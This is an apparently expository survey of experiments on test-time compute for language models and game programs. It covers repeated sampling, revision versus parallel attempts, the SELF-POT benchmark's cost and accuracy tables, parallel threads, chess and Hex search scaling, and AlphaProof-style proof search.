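
Rance and colleagues found that many runs quickly reach an attractor, a group of similar answers that a run is unlikely to leave. If the chance of leaving is 2% per round, for example, more than half of the runs that enter will still be there 30 rounds later. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, covering olympiad mathematics and games, an average of 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds, with a range of 23% to 89%.

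Getting stuck is harmless if the answer is correct. To estimate how often it is harmful, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same problem that both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of these pairs, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other did not. Since only one of the two attractors in each such pair was wrong, at least 7.7% of attractors were wrong on problems that the model could solve. 74.7% of runs ended in an attractor, so escaping from the wrong ones could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

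Their remedy is to pick a model at random for every call from GPT OSS 120B and two weaker open models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. When one model keeps repeating an answer, the others may not. The share of runs that entered an attractor within four rounds fell from 53% with GPT OSS alone to 32% with the mixture. Coverage rose 3.3 points above that of independent attempts.

Coverage here includes correct answers that a later revision replaced. The mixture also replaced correct answers more often, so its final answers were less accurate than those of GPT OSS alone. In tests with recursive self-aggregation, coverage was highest when the system used GPT OSS for about five of every six calls. To balance exploration against keeping correct answers, the system can change the mixture during the run. This improved final accuracy by 2.2 points on the olympiad problems and 2.3 points on the games,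 at a lower cost than GPT OSS alone. Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may get stuck less often or in different ways.

### Repeating layers instead of writing

A model can also take more sequential steps without writing them down. A looped transformer feeds the output of a group of layers back into the same layers several times before it produces a token. Each repetition makes the computation deeper without adding weights. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the intermediate results stay in the model's activations.

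In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on 800 billion tokens. Two layers process the input, a core of four layers repeats r times, and two more layers produce the output. The depth is therefore 2 + 4r + 2, or 132 layers for r = 32. They varied r randomly during training so that the finished model could work with many values of it.

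Raising r in the finished model improved its results on reasoning benchmarks, in some cases dramatically, up to the computation per token typical of a model with 50 billion parameters. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the additional repetitions. However, each repetition depends on the result of the one before, so a token takes much longer at r = 32 than at r = 1.

Later studies disagree about how far this can replace written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Geiping and colleagues' model on arithmetic and found little sign of a step-by-step calculation in its internal states. More repetitions brought only small gains, far short of what models achieve by writing out their steps. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports better results from a much longer training run of 7.7 trillion tokens. Its models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion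 parameters and match conventional models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. But the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the advantage comes from the loops.

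## Experiments on parallel attempts and divided work

Longer reasoning, whether written out or done in repeated layers, makes the user wait longer unless the steps also get faster. A system can run separate attempts at a problem, or work on separate parts of it, at the same time. The usefulness of these parallel methods depends on how often the system delivers a correct answer, how much compute it uses and how long the user waits, but few experiments measure all three.

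### Up to ten thousand attempts

In 2024, developers usually let a language model make one attempt at each problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested what further attempts add. They ran two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, 10,000 times on every problem in four collections: two of mathematics word problems, one of formal proofs and one of competitive programming. All attempts at a problem used the same prompt, so they differed only because the model picks tokens randomly.

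The fifth collection, SWE-bench Lite, consists of 300 real issues, such as bug reports, from public Python projects. A solution is a change to the code that passes the project's unit tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open Chinese model, made 250 separate attempts at each issue inside an agent program that let it navigate and edit files.

Such records also show what a smaller number of attempts would have achieved. If c of N recorded attempts are correct, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include at least one correct attempt is

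estimated coverage = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the number of ways to pick k wrong attempts divided by the number of ways to pick any k. An issue with 5 correct attempts out of 250 therefore counts as 2% solved for k = 1 and 68% for k = 50. Averaging over all problems gives the coverage curve.

Coverage rose on all five collections. On SWE-bench Lite, it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%. Some of the largest relative gains came from very small models. Gemma 2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming, and Pythia 160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But no Pythia model solved any programming problem in 10,000 attempts.

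Some of the coverage on word problems could be luck, because only the final answer is graded and faulty reasoning can still reach the right number. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind correct answers from Llama 3 8B on school problems, and over 90% were valid. They did not report a similar check for Pythia 160M, whose 57% coverage may include many lucky guesses.

Repeated attempts with a cheap model could also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. With the same agent program, five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

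### Coverage and delivered answers

The SWE-bench results use the same tests to select an answer and to score it. A programmer with a new bug often has no test for it yet, and so might not be able to identify a correct repair for some of the 56% of issues solved. The tests also gave inconsistent results on the same solution for 11.3% of the issues, although leaving these issues out hardly changed the findings.

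For the word problems, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting an answer: taking the most common one, the one scored highest by a second model trained to judge responses, or the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of MATH problems that Llama 3 8B solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. On the 128 test problems, the extra attempts produced a correct answer to about 20 more problems, but the selected answer was correct for only about one more.

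Someone with many problems and a limited budget must also decide how to divide attempts among them. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyses the DeepSeek records for the 266 issues with consistent tests. If the agent stays with each issue until it succeeds, it needs an average of 9,576 attempts to solve 15% of the issues. With a method called Reset and Discard, the agent moves to another issue after a failed attempt and removes solved issues from the list. It then needs only 293 attempts, because it no longer spends hundreds of them on an issue it almost never solves. The method solves more issues with the same budget, but it does not help someone who needs one particular issue fixed.

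### Separate attempts or successive revisions

A system can also give the model its earlier answers and ask for a better one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with separate attempts, using Google's PaLM 2 model on 500 MATH problems.

Snell and colleagues first trained PaLM 2 to revise its answers, because asking the models of the time to correct their mathematics achieved little. Each training example contained up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. The researchers preferred wrong answers whose text resembled the correct answer, so that the model would learn to edit a mistake instead of starting again. During the test, the model received its four most recent answers and wrote the next. A second model scored the answers, and the system used these scores to select one.

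The best method depended on the difficulty of the problem. Snell and colleagues ran the model 2,048 times on each problem and sorted the problems into five levels by success rate. With a budget of 128 answers per problem, a single chain of revisions worked best on easy problems, while several shorter chains run in parallel worked better on harder ones. This is probably because the first answer to an easy problem is often nearly right and needs only a correction, while a hard problem may need a different approach, which a fresh attempt is more likely to find. On the hardest problems, extra compute helped very little, however it was used.

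Choosing the mix for each difficulty level gave better results with 64 answers than separate attempts gave with 256. However, this fourfold reduction excludes the 2,048 answers used to estimate each problem's difficulty. The system could reuse some of that work when it solves the problem, but a practical version would need an estimate that requires much less compute.

Saving compute this way can also take longer. With enough hardware, 256 separate answers run in parallel take about as long as the slowest one. A chain of 64 revisions takes as long as 64 answers in a row, and eight parallel chains of eight revisions take as long as eight.

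*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also reports that the best method varies with the model, the judge and the difficulty of the problem. With a method suited to the case, a model with one billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on 500 mathematics problems. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no method was best in every case.

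### Equal tokens and unequal waits

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports a more one-sided result. It tested five open models on two years of the AIME mathematics exam and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the parallel method, a model wrote three, six or nine separate chains of thought, and a vote decided the answer. In the sequential method, the model wrote the same number of steps one after another, each with the earlier ones in view. The sequential method was more accurate in 43 of the 45 combinations of model, test and number of chains (95.6%), with one tie and one narrow loss.

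"Equal budget" here means an equal limit on output tokens, at 4,096 per chain or step. For six of them, and an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, the maximum figures are:

| | Six separate chains | Six successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| Tokens of earlier steps to reread | 0 | 61,440 |
| Time to write the output | 1 minute 22 seconds | 8 minutes 12 seconds |

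The provider can avoid much of the rereading by keeping the key-value cache, but it cannot avoid the sixfold wait. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that refinement takes substantially longer. Given equal time, each parallel chain could be six times as long, and the experiment does not show which method would do better under those conditions.

The 4,096-token limit may also explain much of the advantage. A hard AIME problem can require a longer chain of thought, and voting among six chains that all stop too early is unreliable. The instruction for the second step begins by telling the model to wait and continue its analysis, so the sequential condition resembles one chain with six times the limit. This fits Mirtaheri and colleagues' finding in *Let Me Think!* that voting helps only once each chain is long enough.

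The results are consistent with this explanation. Averaged over the table, refinement leads by 4.5 points on the science questions and by 18.6 on the AIME. The AIME lead averages 32 points for the two Qwen3 models and 9 for the other three. The largest gap is 76.7% against 30.0%, for Qwen3-235B with six chains.

Some of the figures also need checking. In the main results, GPT-OSS-120B with six steps on the 2024 AIME scores 66.7% with refinement and 56.7% with separate chains. But a second table, which compares seven ways of combining the steps, lists at most 56.7% for the same case, which would make the two methods tie.

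Image generation raises the same question of what to count. In *UniT* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a single model draws an image, criticises it and edits it over up to ten rounds. The base model failed to notice its own errors and its images got worse with each round, so Chen and colleagues trained it on about 12,000 examples of successive corrections. Refinement then matched the best of several separate images with 2.5 times less compute, measured in rounds of image generation. At that ratio, four rounds of refinement would match the best of ten separate images. However, the ten images could all be ready after one round, while the refined image needs four.

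*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven earlier controlled studies of test-time compute and the unit each uses to measure its budget. Two use money, the others use samples, arithmetic operations, model calls or tokens, and none uses elapsed time. Only two of the studies include the compute for selecting an answer in the same budget as the compute for generating candidates.

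### SELF-POT: charging for every call

Yang and colleagues published their own test, SELF-POT, in October 2026. It covers 350 tasks, which they fixed before the main runs began:

- 60 competition mathematics problems
- 100 programming problems
- 160 workflows in simulated apps
- 30 tasks on a computer's command line

Five cheaper models tried the tasks with different amounts of compute, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered each task once for comparison. The cost of a configuration includes every model call, whether for solving, judging or criticising.

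In mathematics and programming, a single answer had a generous limit of 131,072 output tokens, though some answers still reached it. The main alternatives were two attempts with a simple selection rule, which could produce up to twice that limit in total, and either three attempts judged by the same model or one round of criticism and revision, each of which could produce up to four times the limit. Actual token use was often lower.

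Each programming problem comes with a few public examples of inputs and correct outputs, and hidden tests decide the score. With two attempts, the software ran both programs on the public examples and kept the one that passed more. The table shows how many of the 100 problems each model solved. In the last two columns, the system chose from the same three candidate programs as the judge but used different selection methods.

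| Model | One answer | Two attempts, public examples | Three attempts, judge | Three attempts, judge with fallback | Three attempts, public examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 97 | 69 | 94 | 94 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 91 | 81 | 90 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 82 | 75 | 76 | 82 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 81 | 55 | 78 | 87 |
| Total of 500 | 419 | 450 | 376 | 437 | 453 |

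Two attempts gained 31 outcomes over one answer and lost none. The lack of losses is partly due to the design. Ties go to the earlier attempt, so a second program can replace the first only if it passes more public examples, and a correct first program normally passes them all. The runs could also reuse the stored single answer as their first attempt, in which case a correct answer was almost certain to be kept.

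With three attempts and a judge, the total fell to 376, which was 8.6 percentage points below the result with one answer. The models had usually written a correct program, but the system failed to submit it. In 81 cases, the final submission was wrong or missing even though at least one candidate was correct. The judge chose a wrong or empty program in 17 of these. In the other 64, there was no valid choice, so the software submitted nothing. GLM-5, for example, wrote a correct program for 88 problems but submitted one for only 55.

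Yang and colleagues then applied a fallback rule to the saved candidates, submitting the first non-empty program whenever the judge gave no usable answer. This recovered 61 correct submissions without extra compute and turned the 8.6-point loss into a 3.6-point gain. The original loss came mainly from how the software handled failures, rather than from the extra attempts themselves.

Selection by public examples did even better, with 453 correct submissions, and cut the cost by 12 to 49% because it needed no judge. Part of the advantage came from better choices in the 98 cases where the candidates included both correct and incorrect programs. The original judge produced a correct submission in 61 of these cases, the fallback rule in 78, and the public examples in 94. The third attempt added little, since public examples still gave 448 correct submissions using only the first two of the same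 candidates.

Yang and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the main results, and each model attempted each task only once per method. A rerun could therefore change the smaller differences. The public examples may work less well on ordinary software, where nobody has prepared examples that catch most mistakes.

### Judging and voting in mathematics

The mathematics problems came without examples to run. With two attempts, the system took a vote, which could hardly change the result because the first answer won whenever the two differed. Three attempts with a judge raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points across the five models (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, from 46 to 52 correct answers on 60 problems.

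The judge was only slightly better than a vote among the same three answers. On 292 complete sets of candidates, the judge got 185 right, or 186 with the fallback rule, while the vote got 182. A difference this small could be due to chance, and voting cost 12 to 21% less. For Qwen3-Next, the three attempts included a correct answer to 38 problems, but the judge picked it for only 30. The judge made a choice each time, so a fallback rule could not help.

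### When revision helps

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a correct one. Suppose a model starts with accuracy p. Let r be the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of correct answers that it spoils. Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, so the change in accuracy is

change = (1 − p) × r − p × d

This is positive when r is greater than p × (r + d), which means that revision helps if

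p < r / (r + d)

For example, if r is 20% and d is 10%, the threshold is two thirds. A model that starts at 50% repairs 10% of all answers and spoils 5%, so its accuracy rises to 55%. A model that starts at 80% repairs 4% and spoils 8%, so its accuracy falls to 76%. The same procedure can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. If the two rates stayed constant over many rounds, both models would approach an accuracy of two thirds.

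This condition can be hard to meet. When Snell and colleagues' trained model revised its answers in a simple chain, about 38% of its correct answers became wrong again. With d at 38%, a model that starts at 20% accuracy needs to repair more than 9.5% of its errors to gain from another round. At 50% it needs to repair more than 38%, and at 80% even repairing every error would not be enough. Snell and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping every version and selecting among them, so a correct answer could still be chosen after a later revision spoiled it.

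In SELF-POT, only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next could hold a full critique along with the original answer, so only they ran the revision method. They considered 320 answers to mathematics and programming problems and chose whether to revise each one. Their revisions corrected two wrong answers and made two correct answers wrong.

| Model and domain | Wrong at first, then correct | Correct at first, then wrong | Change in accuracy |
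|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, mathematics | 2 of 14 | 0 of 46 | +3.3 points |
| Qwen3-Next, mathematics | 0 of 29 | 1 of 31 | −1.7 points |
| DeepSeek, programming | 0 of 1 | 1 of 99 | −1 point |
| Qwen3-Next, programming | 0 of 24 | 0 of 76 | 0 |

These numbers are too small for reliable estimates of r and d, and two of the four changes were not real revisions. One of DeepSeek's repairs replaced an answer that the token limit had cut off. DeepSeek's loss in programming occurred because the critique used up its allowance, and the software then submitted an empty answer in place of the correct program.

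The formula only counts repairs and losses, so it holds whatever causes them. It can predict the effect of revision on new problems only if r and d are about the same on those problems, and both are likely to vary with difficulty. A threshold measured on easy problems may therefore be wrong for hard ones.

### Agents cannot always start again

After an agent sends a message or deletes a file, a second attempt may not begin from the same state. For the app workflows and command-line tasks, SELF-POT therefore had the models write two or four plans, choose one and carry out only that plan. No method improved the average result in either domain. On the app workflows, writing two plans lowered accuracy by an average of 4.2 points across the five models, and writing four lowered it by 4.6.

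Much of this loss occurred because models failed to produce a usable plan or choice, rather than because their plans were poor. MiniMax M2.5 failed in this way in 159 of 160 workflows, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 117 with two plans. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which could follow the procedure, improved from 78 workflows to 82 with two plans and 81 with four, but those gains are small enough to be chance. It therefore remains unclear how much several plans would help an agent that can reliably write and compare them.

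Regular self-review did worse. The model examined its progress after every two steps and added advice to its own record. DeepSeek completed only 55 workflows this way.

### A cheaper model with more attempts

Brown and colleagues' 2024 price comparison suggested that several attempts with a cheap model could replace one with an expensive model. SELF-POT repeats the comparison with current models. For each domain, the table shows the most accurate of the cheaper configurations tested, or the least expensive of those that tied. All of them use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its peak price.

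| Domain | Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | Cost per task | Best cheaper configuration | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57 of 60 | $0.103 | 52, three attempts and a judge | $0.176 |
| Programming | 93 of 100 | $0.028 | 99, one answer | $0.013 |
| App workflows | 148 of 160 | $0.097 | 82, two plans | $0.020 |
| Command line | 13 of 30 | $1.93 | 3, one attempt | $0.307 |

In mathematics, the extra attempts made DeepSeek more expensive than Opus, and it still solved five fewer problems. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is about half as much, the same configuration costs $0.088, slightly less than Opus, but is no more accurate. In programming, DeepSeek was better value with a single answer, so its advantage did not come from extra attempts. Six of Opus's seven failures were due to a software library missing from the test environment, and with the library installed, Opus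 matched DeepSeek's 99 solved problems.

Price per token is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a correct answer. A cheap model may write much more text, and extra attempts multiply the cost of that text. SELF-POT measures this cost in dollars but does not report how long users would wait. Three attempts can run at the same time, but the judge can't start until the slowest one finishes, and a revision can't start until the critique is done.

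### Dividing one task among threads

In all these methods, every attempt covers the whole problem. A model can instead divide the problem into parts, have copies of itself work on them at the same time, and combine the results. Programmers call such parallel lines of work threads.

Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. The model can count the multiples of 3, add the count of multiples of 5, and subtract the count of multiples of 15, which it would otherwise count twice. The three counts don't depend on each other. The graph below shows the dependencies, with an assumed number of tokens for each part.

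```
            plan the count and open threads (60)
              /              |              \
             v               v               v
      multiples of 3   multiples of 5   multiples of 15
        333 (200)        200 (150)         66 (250)
              \              |              /
               v             v             v
              join: 333 + 200 - 66 = 467 (40)
```

The model opens the threads by writing a special marker with an instruction for each. The software then starts a separate thread for every instruction. Each thread has access to the text before the split but not to the other threads' output. When the last thread ends, the software passes the results back to the main thread, which writes the answer.

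The whole process uses 700 tokens. The critical path runs through the longest thread and has 60 + 250 + 40 = 350 tokens, which take 7 seconds at 50 tokens per second. A single chain of thought might need only 600 tokens, taking 12 seconds, because it does not have to write instructions for threads or report their results. Dividing the work therefore uses 17% more tokens but finishes 1.7 times as fast. If opening and joining the threads took another second, the speed-up would fall to 1.5 times. Counting tokens along the critical path can overstate the speed-up, so measuring it requires a timed run.

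The speed-up also depends on how evenly the model divides the work. If the longest thread took 500 of the 600 tokens in the middle part, the critical path would be 600 tokens, and the threads would save no time over the single chain.

Dividing the work does not by itself make the answer more accurate. If each count is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. A single chain has to make the same three counts and faces a similar risk, but a mismatch between its results can reveal an error. Repeated attempts can reduce the risk. With three attempts at each count and a vote, at least two of the three attempts are right 99.3% of the time, and all three votes are right 97.8% of the time. This uses nine threads and 1,900 tokens but takes hardly any longer than before.

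If a task always has the same form, a programmer can decide in advance how to divide it. For open-ended questions, the model has to determine which parts can run separately, and ordinary chains of thought give it few examples because they are written in sequence. Adaptive Parallel Reasoning, Parallel-R1 and ThreadWeaver are research systems that train a language model to open and join threads itself. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, applies a similar idea to tool-using agents in the agent swarm of its assistant Kimi, where one agent hands out subtasks and collects the results.

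Reinforcement learning can teach a model to divide work into parallel threads, but the result depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't directly encourage the model to use three short threads instead of one long chain. Adding a reward for a shorter critical path does, but if that reward is too large, the model could learn to split problems whose parts depend on each other.

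Dependencies limit teams of agents in the same way, as Mieczkowski and colleagues found with chains of programming subtasks. Wang and colleagues compared teams with single agents on the same total budget and scored the quality of the best result, so their experiment does not measure this effect. A team that won did not necessarily finish sooner.

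## Experiments on search and simulation

A chess program can try out moves in memory because the rules determine which position follows from each. Software that computes the consequences of actions is called a simulator. A search with a simulator uses each result to decide what to examine next, whereas separate attempts by a language model do not influence each other.

### One round of tree search

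In game search, a program proposes moves, plays them out, scores the resulting positions, and looks further ahead from the promising ones. The positions form a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for every move. Monte Carlo tree search builds this tree one position at a time. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses this method with a neural network. The network gives each move a prior, which is a probability assigned before the search explores that move, and each position a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win).

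Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a small program of this type. In each round it starts at the root and picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions examined after the move, P is the move's prior, n is the number of earlier rounds that tried the move, and N is the number of visits to the position where the move starts. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high prior but the search has rarely tried.

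Suppose the root has had 16 visits, one to evaluate the root itself and 15 that tried one of three moves:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | 0.6 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Castle | 0.3 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Advance a pawn | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The program simulates taking the pawn and picks the opponent's reply by the same rule, applied from the opponent's side. The resulting position is not yet in the tree. The network values it at −0.8, perhaps because the reply starts a dangerous attack. The program adds the position to the tree and updates every move on the path. The average for taking the pawn falls to (8 × 0.25 − 0.8)/9 = 0.13. With the new bonuses, its score is 0.50 and the score for castling is 0.52, so the program examines castling in the next round. When the search budget runs out, the program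 normally plays the move with the most visits.

Each round depends on the results of earlier ones, so the search is largely sequential. A program can run several rounds at once, but it must then choose each round's path without the results of the others. Braun's program discourages simultaneous rounds from taking the same path, but he still describes a trade-off between playing strength and latency. During training, the program can avoid this problem by playing many games at once and evaluating positions from different games in one batch, which raises throughput without changing any single search.

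### Why depth is expensive

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. Looking two turns ahead (one move by each player) means examining 35², or 1,225, positions. Looking four turns ahead means examining 1.5 million positions, and six turns means 1.8 billion. A thousand times as much compute extends an exhaustive search by only 1.9 turns (log 1,000 / log 35).

Alpha-beta pruning shrinks a chess program's search without changing the move it chooses, as *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) notes. Suppose the program has found that castling leads to an equal position at worst, and then examines taking a pawn. If the first reply it examines wins its queen, it can skip the other replies, because taking the pawn is already worse than castling. If the program always tries the best moves first, it needs to examine every move for one player but only one for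 the other. The number of positions then grows by a factor of about √35, or 5.9, per turn, so a thousandfold increase in compute adds about four turns.

A learned evaluation lets the program stop at any position and estimate who is winning, instead of playing the game to its end. The priors also narrow the search. If they concentrate it on three moves per turn, a thousandfold increase in compute lets the program search about six turns deeper. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this narrowing can change the result, because the program may hardly explore a strong move with a tiny prior.

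### Thinking time in chess and poker

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, which is 76% for a lead of 200 Elo points.

*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports an experiment in which each extra turn of search depth added about 200 Elo points to a chess program's rating. If each extra turn requires searching 5.9 times as many positions, ten times as much compute adds 1.3 turns, or about 260 points. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a similar gain, 242 points, in chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had estimated 200 points. But software also improved over this period, so the historical figure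 does not isolate the effect of compute.

Braun's tests come closer to isolating the effect of search because they vary the amount of search while keeping the model fixed. At each search budget, the model played 100 games against each of two settings of the chess program Stockfish 13. The table gives the rating from the more evenly matched opponent, with a margin of error of about 50 points.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over previous row |
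|---|---|---|
| None (network's first choice) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The largest budget takes an estimated five seconds or less per move. With faster hardware, the program could play equally well in less time or better in the same five seconds, though the last tenfold increase in searches improved its play far less than the increase from 100 to 1,000. Parallel search may account for part of the smaller gain, since the program ran four rounds at once at 10,000 searches and 16 at 100,000.

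Poker is harder to search because players cannot see each other's cards. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, describes Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017. Libratus prepared a detailed strategy for the early rounds and a rough one for the rest of the game. When play reached a later round, it computed a finer strategy in real time and made sure this still fitted the overall plan.

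A better search method can also greatly reduce the hardware a program needs. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* describes a poker program that stops its search at a fixed depth and lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game, so the program must prepare for all of them. It ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and defeated two earlier top programs. A program of that strength would previously have required a supercomputer. Because the programs differ in method as well as compute, these matches do not show how much strength a given amount of extra thinking time adds.

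### Training compute and test-time compute in Hex

A developer can also make a game program stronger by training it longer. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how the two uses of compute trade off in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions during training, had them play each other, and used a program that plays these boards perfectly to set the top of the playing-strength scale.

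All models searched 64 positions per move during training. To measure the trade-off between training and test-time compute, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions for models trained on the 9×9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a model reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the test-time compute, until the search was down to a single position.

For example, if a model trained with 10^15 operations uses 300 million per move, one trained with 10^16 should match it with about 20 million. The extra training takes 9 × 10^15 operations and saves 280 million per move, so it reduces total compute after about 32 million moves. A developer who needs only a few games would use less compute by relying on search. Jones was surprised that the trade-off was so regular. His explanation is that search only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve play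 across all possible positions.

Jones also found that a player with twice as much training compute as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. The win rate would also be two thirds if each player drew random numbers, the player with twice the compute drew twice as many, and the highest number won. Jones says this resemblance to repeated sampling may be a coincidence.

Later studies support parts of Jones's findings. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similarly regular gains from training compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. But the original AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero fell well below the predicted curve, and the paper warns that its law may not describe Go, chess or shogi. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible curve to Jones's data on test-time search, and the curve extrapolated accurately.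 Neither study confirms the exchange rate of 10 to 15 in another game, and Jones cautioned that such smooth scaling might be peculiar to Hex.

### AlphaProof and search for proofs

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, which are written in small steps called tactics. After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or lists the goals that remain to be proved, and the proof is complete when none remain. Lean can therefore serve the same role as the rules of chess, with the list of remaining goals as the position and a tactic as the move.

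AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and searches over proof steps in Lean. In 2024 it solved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people translated them into Lean. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others.

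AlphaProof spent part of that time training. It generated variations of the problem, tried to prove or disprove them, and reinforced the steps that worked, repeating this until it could solve the original. For a claim about all whole numbers, a variation might cover only even numbers or add a helpful assumption. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the target and its variants as a curriculum for that one problem. This use of compute changes the model's weights, so the boundary between training and test time largely disappears, whereas it is clear in Jones's experiment.

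### AlphaEvolve and graded scores

In programming, an automatic test can take the place of the rules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that FunSearch combined a language model with evolutionary search and an automatic evaluator. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 coding agent, builds on the same idea. The language model proposes changes to a program, the evaluator runs and scores the result, and the model then works from the better programs. Candidates from the same generation can run in parallel, but each generation depends on the previous one's scores.

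Evolutionary search works best when scores are graded. A program that runs 5% faster is a useful step towards one that runs 50% faster, but a proof with one missing step fails just as a worthless one does. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaProof Nexus, a system for research mathematics, handles this problem. A cheaper language model compares unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and each proof gets an Elo rating from these comparisons. The system then uses a formula related to the one in AlphaZero's tree search to choose which proofs to extend. The ratings are unverified, but Lean checks the finished proof.

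### From AlphaProof to simple loops

In AlphaProof Nexus, a general language model directs the work and can call AlphaProof as a tool. In an example session, the model planned for five minutes, broke its proof into four goals and sent them to AlphaProof, which proved three in ten minutes. The model then split the fourth into smaller steps. After further edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in 2 minutes 40 seconds.

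In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that the full system had solved 9 of 353 open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. That figure excludes the cost of the search on the 344 problems it failed to solve. Aarhus University, where one of the researchers works, says the system ran "over hours or days".

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried other systems on the nine problems the full system had solved. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of them. A basic agent that alternated between writing with the language model and checking with Lean solved all nine. On the six problems they compared in detail, the full system was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two but cost about twice as much on the other four. These costs leave out AlphaProof's own computation, an estimated $60 per problem, but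 including it would not change the outcome beyond the margin of error. Because the comparison covers only problems the full system had solved, it cannot show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the others.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) took the simple approach further in *h1*. Their program, also called h1, lets a model edit a proof, see Lean's response after every edit, and search Lean's library. When the final check rejects a proof, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, with a limit of about $0.30 per problem, h1 solved 50 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, as many as AlphaProof had. With a limit of $4.89, it solved 64. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 78, and it also settled 8 of 236 problems listed as open. Newer models may have seen some of the known solutions in training, but Moalla and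 colleagues could not measure this.

The experiments also compare longer attempts with more attempts. On five Erdős problems, a single attempt with Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Matching or beating that rate with groups of three attempts cost $202. At larger budgets, repeated attempts worked better. Long attempts can also be slow, and one successful proof took 95 hours of active work.

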